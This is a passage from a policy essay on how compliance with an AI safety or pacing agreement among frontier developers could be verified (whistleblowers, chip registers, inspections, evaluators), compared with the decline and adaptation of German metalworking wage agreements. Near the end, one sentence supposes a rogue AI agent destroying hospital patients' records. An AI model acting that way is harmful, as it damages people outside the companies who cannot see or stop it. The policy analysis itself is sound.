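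Whistleblowers can report things that evaluators and chip monitoring miss. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers send employees on regular visits to an office that the inspectors control. Each employee would check what the company had declared about that employee's work. All visits would last the same amount of time so that managers could not tell who had reported a problem.

A violation is more likely to be reported when more people know about it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. If each of 300 people had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so would be 95 percent. With 20 people, it would be 18 percent. The real chances are probably lower, because colleagues' decisions are not independent and a company planning to cheat would choose loyal staff. These chances will fall further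 as AI does more of the research.

### Readiness, cost and secrecy

The reports by Scher and Thiergart and by Baker and colleagues, two of the most thorough studies of verification, broadly agree on what is ready. Scher and Thiergart think most of the methods they cover need years of research, but that inspectors with enough physical access could often do without them. Baker and colleagues describe six possible layers of checks. National intelligence, whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need little new technology. It will probably be possible to evade the other three (security features inside chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use) until researchers make substantial progress.

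The chip-based layers could be very expensive. Baker and colleagues are doubtful about features inside existing chips, because researchers have repeatedly broken similar ones and manufacturers usually cannot fix hardware flaws. They calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, almost four times the price of the one-gigawatt site in the earlier example. Adding monitoring devices to existing chips would be cheaper, though it might take millions of devices. Scher and Thiergart think one version, a secure processor that supervises an AI chip, could be ready to install after less than two years of design and testing.

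Research on these devices has received very little money, no more than a frontier developer can spend on compute in a day. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for supervisory processors in 2024, and an expected $2 million to $10 million for hardware methods more generally in 2025.

Companies will probably worry more about secrecy than about cost. Under the scheme that Baker and colleagues describe, a developer would declare its model weights, training data, code and records of use, which are most of what a competitor would want to steal. To protect them, the inspectors would supply and guard a small cluster of computers, while the developer controlled every connection out of the room. The developer could then load its secrets onto the cluster, and little more than a pass or fail result would leave the room. Scher and Thiergart call for similar shared facilities but admit that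 it would be hard to provide computers that both sides trust.

They also propose a cheaper check that reveals much less to inspectors. Inspectors would limit how quickly data can pass between groups of, say, 128 chips. Chips that answer customers' questions exchange little data with other groups, but chips training a large model together usually exchange a lot. A site with these limits could serve customers without being much use for frontier training, and inspectors would never need to see its code. Training methods that need less communication are improving quickly, though, so the limit might not work for long.

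An evaluator who works inside a company learns far more than whether the company passed, and keeps that knowledge after the evaluation ends. The company could reasonably insist that evaluators not join a competitor for a year, though California's ban on non-competes may make that hard to enforce.

### One government or several

Checking a few American companies is much easier than checking China. The US government can order Amazon to hand over its records, question a developer's engineers under oath and prosecute those who lie. It can also usually assume that Nvidia, Amazon and Anthropic are not all conspiring to deceive it. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expects that regulators will need to watch only 5 to 10 very large companies. He suggests they start with advance notice of training runs and reports on data-centre use, and add inspections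 later.

Developers that police each other without a government have fewer options. Ansari finds that self-regulation is suited only to methods that each company can adopt on its own, such as keeping records and cutting off customers who break the rules. A developer is unlikely to open its data centres to a rival's inspectors.

A rival government could help its companies cheat. It might control the cloud provider, the electricity company and perhaps the chipmaker, so inspectors could not rely on any of them to contradict the developer. It could also intimidate whistleblowers. Ansari therefore considers methods that don't require trusting these parties, including counters inside chips and cryptographic proof of training, among the best suited to a treaty, but they are also among the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that developing these chip features would take 18 months to four years,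 and spreading them widely another four years. If work began today, the features would be in wide use between mid-2032 and late 2034. In the numerical example, satellites would have become unreliable by early 2030.

Rival states have managed to check each other's nuclear weapons, partly by spying. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national governments. Spying doesn't need the other side's permission, but a government may be unwilling to explain how it learned of a violation, which makes it harder to convince third countries that one occurred.

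When an American developer uses a data centre in Malaysia, the US government can demand the company's records and question its managers, but it needs Malaysia's consent to inspect the building. If an American cloud provider owns the site, the government can demand the provider's records too. If a local company owns it, the developer's own records may be all the government can get. The US government could make access for inspectors a condition of allowing chip exports there.

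Belfield would apply a similar condition to whole countries. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and countries without a certificate could not import the most advanced chips. Unlike the current export controls, this would give foreign governments and their companies something to gain by accepting inspections. The plan would do little to persuade a country that can make its own chips. Belfield also expects such institutions to take years or decades to build.

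Even a reliable inspection may be a weak deterrent if it comes only once a year. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave open what the other parties should do once they find a violation.

### When researchers or releases move

Most of these methods follow hardware, so they work poorly when a developer moves something else.

| Method | If researchers leave for a company outside the agreement | If the developer changes where it releases a model |
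|---|---|---|
| Chip register and location checks | Show nothing until the new employer obtains more chips | Show nothing, since the same chips can serve any country |
| Data-centre inspection | Cannot detect what the researchers know | May show that a model is serving customers, but not who they are |
| Partial re-running | Cannot show whether a rival is using the same methods | Confirms how the company trained the model, not where it sells it |
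| Embedded evaluators | Notice the departure but cannot follow | Know about the launch plans, but cannot follow weights after publication |
| Whistleblowers | Former colleagues rarely know what the researchers tell their new employer | Many employees know about a launch, but few may know of a private deal |

Regulators can check releases more easily, by trying to buy the product. If a developer claims to have withdrawn a model from Europe, an official in Brussels can open an account and see whether it works. If a model's weights are open, anyone can download the file and compare its digital fingerprint with that of the version the evaluators tested. Neither check reveals a model that the company keeps for itself or supplies privately to a few customers.

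Nothing comparable exists for know-how. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would monitor where AI researchers work. This might reveal a team gathering at a company that had declared no compute, which would be a good reason to inspect that company. But a government would have to watch people who had done nothing wrong, and researchers who know officials are tracking their jobs may be less willing to resign in protest.

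## Manufacturers in coordinated market economies compared

German manufacturers, like AI developers, had money to gain by breaking or leaving their agreements, and they could build factories in cheaper countries. Many stayed for decades anyway, and those that left did so in ways an AI developer might copy. However, a wage agreement is much easier to check than a limit on AI training. A German metalworker can see from a payslip whether an employer is keeping to the industry's agreement, and can complain to the union or sue if the pay is too low.

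### What a German manufacturer loses by leaving

Hall and Soskice argue that firms can keep cooperative promises when they have institutions for exchanging information, monitoring each other and punishing defectors. Firms also need somewhere to talk, so that each can learn what the others want and how they are likely to behave. Germany is their main example of a country where firms have all of this.

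The metalworking industry includes carmakers, machine builders and electrical companies such as Siemens. Regional employers' associations negotiate pay with the union, IG Metall, and the other regions usually follow whichever settles first. In 2024 the coastal region and Bavaria settled first, in November. More than 632,570 employees had joined warning strikes over two weeks before the settlement, according to industriAll Europe's *New agreement for the workers of the metal and electrical industry* (2024). That was roughly one in six people in the industry. A company that leaves its association loses legal advice and support during strikes, and may have to deal with the union alone.

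The wage agreements set similar pay for similar skills, which makes it harder for companies to lure away each other's workers, so companies are more willing to pay for training. Employers' associations and unions supervise a publicly subsidised apprenticeship system, agree on what each trade must learn, and press large companies to take their share of apprentices. A manufacturer that moves to a country without such a system has to train its workers itself, and may then lose them to a competitor that does no training.

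Employees in each company can elect a works council with considerable authority over layoffs and working conditions. The council cannot stop the owners from closing a plant, but the owners must negotiate with it first and usually compensate the workers who lose their jobs. In companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers' representatives also hold half the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints the managers and approves major decisions. The shareholders in effect choose the board's chair, who can break a tie.

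German manufacturers traditionally also had patient investors. Banks, suppliers and other companies owned shares in them, sat on their boards and knew how their projects were going, so a company could still borrow after one bad year. Hall and Soskice cite a study of how exporters responded when a stronger currency made their goods more expensive abroad. British firms tended to raise their foreign prices to protect their profits, while German firms held their prices and accepted lower profits to keep their customers. A manufacturer that moved abroad would have to raise money from people who knew it mainly through its published accounts.

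These arrangements encourage companies and workers to invest in things that have little value elsewhere, such as skills specific to one industry or a machine designed with a particular supplier. Hall and Soskice therefore expect manufacturers in coordinated market economies to be less willing to move abroad for cheap labour than those in liberal ones. They still expect some companies to move single activities to countries whose institutions suit them, as German drug companies did when they opened research laboratories in the United States.

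The theory is better at explaining why a company would stay in Germany than why it would stay in the wage agreement. A company that quits the agreement but keeps its factory in Stuttgart can still hire people trained by other companies, borrow from the same bank and buy from the same suppliers. Most exits since the 1990s have been of this kind.

### Why employers may agree on wages

Employers that agree on what to pay are fixing the price of labour, which would normally violate competition law. The European Court of Justice dealt with this in *Albany* (1999). Albany, a Dutch textile company, refused to pay into a pension fund that employers and unions in its industry had set up and the government had made compulsory. It argued, among other things, that the arrangement restricted competition.

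The court held that European competition law does not apply to agreements reached through collective bargaining between employers and workers that aim to improve conditions of work and employment. It reasoned that such agreements inevitably restrict competition somewhat, and that employers and unions could not pursue their social goals if competition law applied to the agreements. The United States similarly exempts collective bargaining.

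An AI pacing agreement would probably fail both parts of the *Albany* test, because developers would make it with each other and mainly to protect the public. BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen can all bargain with IG Metall over wages, but the exemption did not cover their collusion over diesel emissions. A union representing researchers could in principle bargain with several developers over dangers in their laboratories, but extending such an agreement to cover how fast the developers may train models would be much harder.

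### Members without the agreement

A company that leaves an employers' association in Germany may have to keep paying its existing staff the agreed rates for some time. Haipeter and Rosenbohm, in *Decentralised Bargaining in Germany*, explain that the terms of an expired agreement apply until a new one replaces them. Safety pledges by AI developers have no such rule, so Anthropic could drop its unconditional promise to pause on the day it published a new policy.

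From the 1990s, German employers' associations let companies remain members without following the collective agreement. These OT members (*ohne Tarifbindung*, "without being bound by the collective agreement") still get advice and lobbying. Associations created the status because they feared these companies would otherwise leave. The Federal Labour Court accepted it in principle in 2006. By the early 2020s, OT members of the regional metalworking associations outnumbered the members that followed the agreement, though they were mostly smaller and employed far fewer people.

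An association that lets companies join without accepting its agreement keeps its income but gives up its main sanction, because it can no longer threaten to withhold services from companies that reject the agreement. An AI association could make the same mistake. The Frontier Model Forum would look stronger with every developer as a member, but members would have little reason to accept limits if they could receive warnings about threats without doing so.

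Collective agreements cover a much smaller share of German employees than they did in the 1990s. In 1998, 76 percent of employees in western Germany and 63 percent in the east worked for a company that followed an industry or company agreement, according to an annual survey by the Institute for Employment Research. By 2023 the shares had fallen to about 51 and 44 percent. Part of the decline came from new companies that never joined and from the growth of services, where unions are weaker. Many companies outside the agreements say they use them as a guide, but their workers can't enforce that.

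### The Pforzheim accord

Companies covered by the agreements also gained more freedom. An opening clause lets a company depart from the terms of an industry agreement, sometimes by paying less or demanding longer hours. IAB-Forum's *Opening clauses in collective agreements* explains that most such clauses concerned working time until the late 1990s, but clauses on pay are now common.

The best-known change in metalworking came in February 2004, when IG Metall and the employers signed an accord in the southern city of Pforzheim. Before then, a plant generally had to be in crisis to fall below the agreed standards (Iwasa 2012, *Pforzheim Accord in 2004 and IG Metall*). The accord also allowed healthier companies to do so if this would help secure jobs over the long term. CBS News reported in 2004 that managers and workers at a plant needed union leaders to endorse any local deal to work longer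 hours to save jobs.

Haipeter and Rosenbohm call this "organised" decentralisation and contrast it with the "wild" kind, in which employers leave their association or take up OT membership. In the organised kind, the union checks a company's application, sets up a bargaining committee and leads the negotiations. It relies on the works council to monitor whether the company does what it agreed to do.

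A pacing agreement could include a similar procedure. A developer that needed to train a model sooner than the agreement allowed, for example to defend hospitals against cyberattacks, could apply for an exception, show evaluators its safeguards and accept restrictions on internal use. This option would give it less reason to leave the agreement. However, exceptions could become routine, and in metalworking they spread quickly.

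### Siemens and the Hungarian offer

In March 2004, a month after the accord, Siemens said it would move at least 2,000 jobs from two phone plants in Bocholt and Kamp-Lintfort to Hungary unless the union helped it cut costs. It estimated that production cost 30 percent less in Hungary than in Germany. Hungary joined the European Union that May, so from then on Siemens could have built phones there and sold them in Germany without anyone's permission.

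The union gave way in June. According to Eurofound's *Siemens deal launches debate on longer working hours* (2004), the roughly 4,000 workers at the two plants agreed to work 40 hours a week instead of 35 without extra pay. They also gave up their holiday and Christmas bonuses, worth about a month's pay, for a performance payment of at most 45 percent of a month's pay. Together these changes cut pay per hour by at least 16 percent. In return, Siemens promised to keep the jobs for two years and, reportedly, to invest €30 million.

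Siemens got this without leaving its employers' association, which signed the deal with the union, as the text in IG Metall NRW's *Erste Erläuterungen zum Ergänzungstarifvertrag Siemens AG Bocholt/Kamp-Lintfort* (2004) confirms. Siemens also agreed that any of its 105 German sites could make such a deal only after exhausting other options. The threat to leave therefore changed the terms of the agreement but did not end it.

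By mid-July the metalworking employers knew of about 50 plants with deals of this type and about 50 more that were negotiating one. DaimlerChrysler wanted its workers to help it save €500 million a year. It warned that it might otherwise cut 6,000 jobs in southern Germany and build its new C-class car in South Africa or in Bremen, another German site, where workers had fewer paid breaks and public holidays. IG Metall estimated that more than 60,000 people joined protests. Later that month the two sides agreed on the savings in exchange for long job guarantees.

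Siemens handed its mobile phone business to the Taiwanese company BenQ in 2005. BenQ stopped funding the German subsidiary in September 2006, less than three months after Siemens's job guarantee expired. The Kamp-Lintfort plant closed, and the workers, who had accepted lower pay, lost their jobs. To cover a similar case, a safety agreement would need to require any company that buys a developer or its model weights to take on the developer's obligations.

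### Volkswagen since 2024

Volkswagen negotiates its own agreements with IG Metall instead of following the industry one. In 2024 it cancelled a job guarantee dating from 1994 and considered closing German plants. The two sides settled that December after large strikes. Volkswagen could cut more than 35,000 jobs in Germany by 2030, but it promised no compulsory layoffs before the end of that year and gave guarantees about investment.

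Less than two years later, in September 2026, Volkswagen's supervisory board unanimously approved a plan to cut 100,000 jobs worldwide by the end of the decade, including about 50,000 already agreed, according to Gulf News' *Volkswagen says cutting 100,000 jobs by end of decade*. Management and the union also accepted that the long-term future of four German plants could not be guaranteed. Volkswagen gave notice on 10 of its 13 collective agreements, according to World Socialist Web Site's *VW management, IG Metall union and works council escalate attacks* (2026), which is hostile to both the company and the union.

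Volkswagen and its works council disagree about whether the company has broken the 2024 settlement. Volkswagen says it will keep the job guarantee until the end of 2030, according to UA.News' *Volkswagen plans 12,000 more job cuts by 2030*. But Daniela Cavallo, who chairs the works council, accused it of a flagrant breach for cancelling new production technology meant for its Wolfsburg factory, as cash.ch's *Betriebsrat* reported. A company can keep the promise that is easiest to check, such as not dismissing anyone, while cancelling the investment that would have made the jobs last.

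Volkswagen's wage talks began on 24 November. Management wants to freeze German workers' pay in 2027 and 2028 and have staff work longer for the same pay when needed, according to The Straits Times' *Volkswagen confronts union over costs in face of strike threat*. The union says it could strike from 1 January. Volkswagen expects a core operating margin of no more than 1 percent in 2026, compared with 5.9 percent in 2024, after American tariffs and weak sales in China. The settlement was meant to last six years, but Volkswagen's business had changed after two years.

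Volkswagen's workers also have an unusual veto. A 1960 law requires two-thirds of the supervisory board to approve opening or relocating a plant, and is widely interpreted as covering closures too. A plan therefore needs 14 of the board's 20 votes, and labour holds ten. At other German carmakers, a simple majority would normally be enough. But a company can bargain over the rules that prevent it from leaving. In September, Volkswagen's board asked management to design a new decision-making structure with different approval thresholds, which may weaken the unions.

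### Erosion or adaptation

The sociologist Wolfgang Streeck interprets these changes as erosion. In *Re-Forming Capitalism* (2009), he argued that German companies had gradually freed themselves from obligations in wage bargaining, finance and other areas, and that small changes in each had added up to a different system. He had argued earlier that companies benefit from some rules they would never choose for themselves. For example, a company that cannot easily dismiss workers has more reason to train them. If he is right, arrangements that companies may leave whenever they find them burdensome will tend to disappear, even if keeping them would benefit the companies.

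The political scientist Kathleen Thelen is less pessimistic about the part that remains. In *Varieties of Liberalization* (2014), she argued that coordination had survived in manufacturing while much of the service sector went without it. To explain how this can happen, Hall and Thelen (2009) argue in *Institutional change in varieties of capitalism* that companies and unions constantly test what they can get away with, so an institution lasts only while enough powerful groups support it. It can change when some members defect, when members reinterpret an old rule or when they formally reform the institution. On this view, the Pforzheim accord was an adaptation that kept companies such as Siemens inside the agreement.

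Both sides accept that coverage has fallen. They disagree mainly about whether the core will hold, and the evidence is mixed. A union that can bring 632,570 people out on strike in two weeks is still powerful. But Siemens and Volkswagen belonged to the core, and both used the possibility of moving or closing plants to get better terms. Hall and Soskice described another strain in 2001. Large companies with international supply chains could no longer tolerate a stoppage, so they vetoed lockouts, in which employers shut workers out during a dispute. Associations then found it harder to resist wage demands, and smaller companies left because they could not pay the higher wages.

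Erosion better describes the decline in how many companies follow the agreements, while adaptation better describes how the remaining companies behave. A safety agreement could less easily tolerate losing members than a wage agreement can. A metalworker in a covered factory still gets the agreed wage when a factory in the next town leaves, but if half the world's frontier developers left a pacing agreement, people everywhere would be exposed to whatever those developers built.

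### Factories compared with data centres

The table compares the things that manufacturers and AI developers move.

| What moves | Cost | Speed | Can the company reverse it? | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car factory | Often more than €1 billion, plus compensation for workers at the old one | About three to seven years | Hardly, once workers and suppliers have dispersed | Works councils can delay it; labour can veto it at Volkswagen |
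| Data centre | About $30 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt | One to four years, or less if the developer can rent | Yes, if it keeps enough compute at home | Governments, through chip exports, permits and power; the owner of the chips |
| Skilled metalworker | Lost seniority and perhaps a new language | Weeks to change employer, months to change country | Usually | Almost nobody within the EU |
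| AI researcher | Little within California; visas and moving costs abroad | Weeks to change employer, months to change country | The person can return, but the former employer cannot take back the knowledge | Immigration officials; former employers where non-competes are legal; China for some of its own researchers |
| Exported goods | Lost sales and idle dealers | Weeks to months | Yes, and it can recall faulty goods | Customs and product-safety officials |
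| Model release | Lost sales | Minutes | Yes for a hosted model, no for open weights | Regulators and app stores; nobody once people have copied the weights |

BMW's plant in Debrecen, Hungary, is a recent example of the first row. BMW announced the plant in 2018, paused the project during the pandemic, and began production in 2025 after investing more than €2 billion. A one-gigawatt data centre costs many times as much but can open sooner.

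Government restrictions can make a frontier developer less mobile than a manufacturer. BMW could build in Hungary without the German government's permission, whereas a developer that tried to leave the United States might face chip controls and a freeze on its payments.

However, a data centre has fewer local ties than a factory. About 60,000 people work at Volkswagen's Wolfsburg site, while a very large data centre needs perhaps a few hundred to two thousand once it is running, so it can be staffed without retraining much of the local workforce. Its chips can also run another company's models the next day, whereas a press that stamps doors for one car is of little use to anyone else. In Hall and Soskice's terms, compute is a "switchable" asset, and companies with such assets have less need for institutions that protect long-term relationships.

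Growth also makes compute more mobile. Manufacturers seldom dismantle a working factory. DaimlerChrysler threatened to build its next car elsewhere, and a developer would place its next training run elsewhere. A car model lasts about seven years, so a carmaker that put all its new investment abroad would still depend on its German plants for a long time. A developer that did the same could have most of its compute in the new location after two years, at the current rate of growth.

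Developers differ from manufacturers even more in their releases. A carmaker that withdraws from a market leaves behind dealers, spare parts and customers who need repairs, whereas a developer can withdraw a hosted model by switching it off. A developer that has released open weights is in a worse position than a carmaker, which can at least ask owners to return a faulty car.

### Institutions among AI developers

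| | German metalworking | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that must coordinate | Thousands | Perhaps five to ten |
| Association | Signs legally binding agreements; can withdraw services and strike support | Shares research and warnings; can expel a member |
| Organised labour | About two million IG Metall members, works councils and seats on boards | No comparable union; letters, resignations and whistleblowers |
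| Investors | Once mainly banks and other companies, now more international funds | Cloud and chip companies, venture capital and stock-market investors |
| Shared suppliers | Parts makers such as Bosch | Nvidia, TSMC and a few cloud companies |
| Enforcement | Workers and unions can go to court | No penalty in most agreements, and legal risk for joint sanctions |

The small number of AI developers is their main advantage. Their chief executives could meet in one room, and each would quickly notice if another stopped attending. But each defection also does more damage, because a frontier developer that leaves a group of six may soon have the best model, while a metalworking company that leaves a group of several thousand takes little business from the others.

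AI developers also own parts of each other, much as German companies did. Hall and Soskice report that in 1999 long-term shareholders and banks together controlled an average of 39 percent of the shares in Germany's 30 leading listed companies. Many German companies and banks sold such holdings after a tax reform made selling cheaper. In AI, Microsoft owns roughly 27 percent of OpenAI, with rights to its intellectual property until 2032 and a share of its revenue until 2030, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. Amazon and Alphabet have large stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft and Nvidia also agreed to invest in it in November 2025.

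These holdings could weaken the race a little. In Gan's model, much of the race comes from the prize for arriving first. If OpenAI arrives first and takes a dollar of value from Microsoft, Microsoft recovers about 27 cents through its stake. That gives Microsoft slightly less reason to hurry, but OpenAI recovers nothing similar when Microsoft wins. The holdings also do little to reduce rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic, where the pressure to move quickly is strongest.

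The owners also have reasons to prefer speed. Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026, and Alphabet recorded about $28.7 billion in unrealised gains related to AI, according to AI Central. A long pause might turn such gains into losses. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also earn more when developers rent more compute from them. German banks and cross-shareholders could wait for profits because they expected a stable relationship, but an investor who is willing to wait for profits can still want rapid progress.

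Shared suppliers could be more useful. German investors learned about a company partly from its suppliers and customers. Nvidia and the cloud companies similarly know a great deal about what each developer orders and uses. A supplier that serves several developers would be well placed to notice if one were secretly building up compute, but it might not want to report a good customer.

AI companies have also created a club whose members would miss its benefits if they were expelled. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, a consortium that uses its Mythos model to find security flaws in critical infrastructure. Members share technical information and get access to the model, which the public cannot use. Losing that access could hurt a company more than expulsion from an association that mainly publishes research, so such a club could require its members to follow safety rules. But this would work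 best on companies that depend on Anthropic's models, and OpenAI and Google have powerful models of their own.

### Whether Americans could copy the German arrangement

Hall and Soskice doubted that liberal market economies could easily build this kind of coordination. Companies need experience of bargaining with each other before they trust the results, and a government can encourage strong associations but cannot create them by decree. They thought it was easier for a coordinated economy to become more liberal, since it can deregulate without learning much. The decline in German coverage is consistent with that.

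AI developers have some of the experience that Hall and Soskice considered necessary. Many of their leaders and researchers have worked together, often at OpenAI or Google, and know each other's views on safety well. But familiarity does not always produce trust. Musk, for example, helped found OpenAI and later sued it.

One German practice might be fairly easy to borrow. German courts accept unusually open-ended clauses in contracts between companies if the clauses rest on the standards of the relevant industry association. The association can update the standard as technology changes without the companies having to rewrite their contract. An American cloud computing contract could require a developer to follow a published safety standard and let the cloud company end the contract if the developer did not. Each cloud company would have to decide independently to include such a clause, to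 limit the antitrust risk.

American institutions tie developers to the United States in a different way. Hall and Soskice think liberal market economies are better at radical innovation because companies can quickly hire whole teams, buy other companies and attract venture capital. They compared European patents in 30 fields and found that American companies specialised in fields such as semiconductors and biotechnology, while German companies specialised in ones such as machine tools and transport. But in 2004 the political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor found that support for the theory depended heavily on including the United States, which is exceptional in other ways too.

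If they are right about the United States, an AI developer that moved to Germany would lose the flexible hiring and risk capital it depends on. This gives it a reason to stay in California and accept some regulation, but not to cooperate with its competitors, because the same institutions let it hire their staff and raise billions to overtake them.

### The people an agreement protects

A wage agreement protects workers who know about it, notice a breach within a month and can stop work together. In return, German unions may not strike over the terms of an agreement while it is in force. Volkswagen will lose this protection from strikes in January because it gave notice to end its agreements.

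Most of the people a safety agreement protects are outside the companies, such as hospital patients whose records a rogue agent might destroy and people in countries with no AI developers. They cannot see a breach, and they have no contract to enforce or work to withhold. Researchers can act for them to some extent, since a disaster would harm researchers too, but many also own shares that may rise if their company moves faster. Metalworkers also have mixed interests, but those at Siemens who accepted longer hours to save their jobs bore the burden themselves. Researchers who accepted weaker safety rules to protect their company would impose most of the risk on other people.

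A government can represent those people. Germany's labour ministry, for example, can extend a collective agreement to workers at companies that never signed it, according to Haipeter and Rosenbohm. Both sides must ask for the extension, a committee of employers and unions must approve it, and it must be in the public interest. The ministry uses this power fairly rarely. A similar power over an AI agreement would let the companies and outside safety experts work out the details before the government applied them to all developers, including new ones.

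The extension would still apply only within Germany. Germany could not have made the industry's wages compulsory at a Siemens factory in Hungary. It also could not have kept out phones made there, because both countries were in the same single market. A government that applied its AI rules to systems sold in its country would not have this problem.
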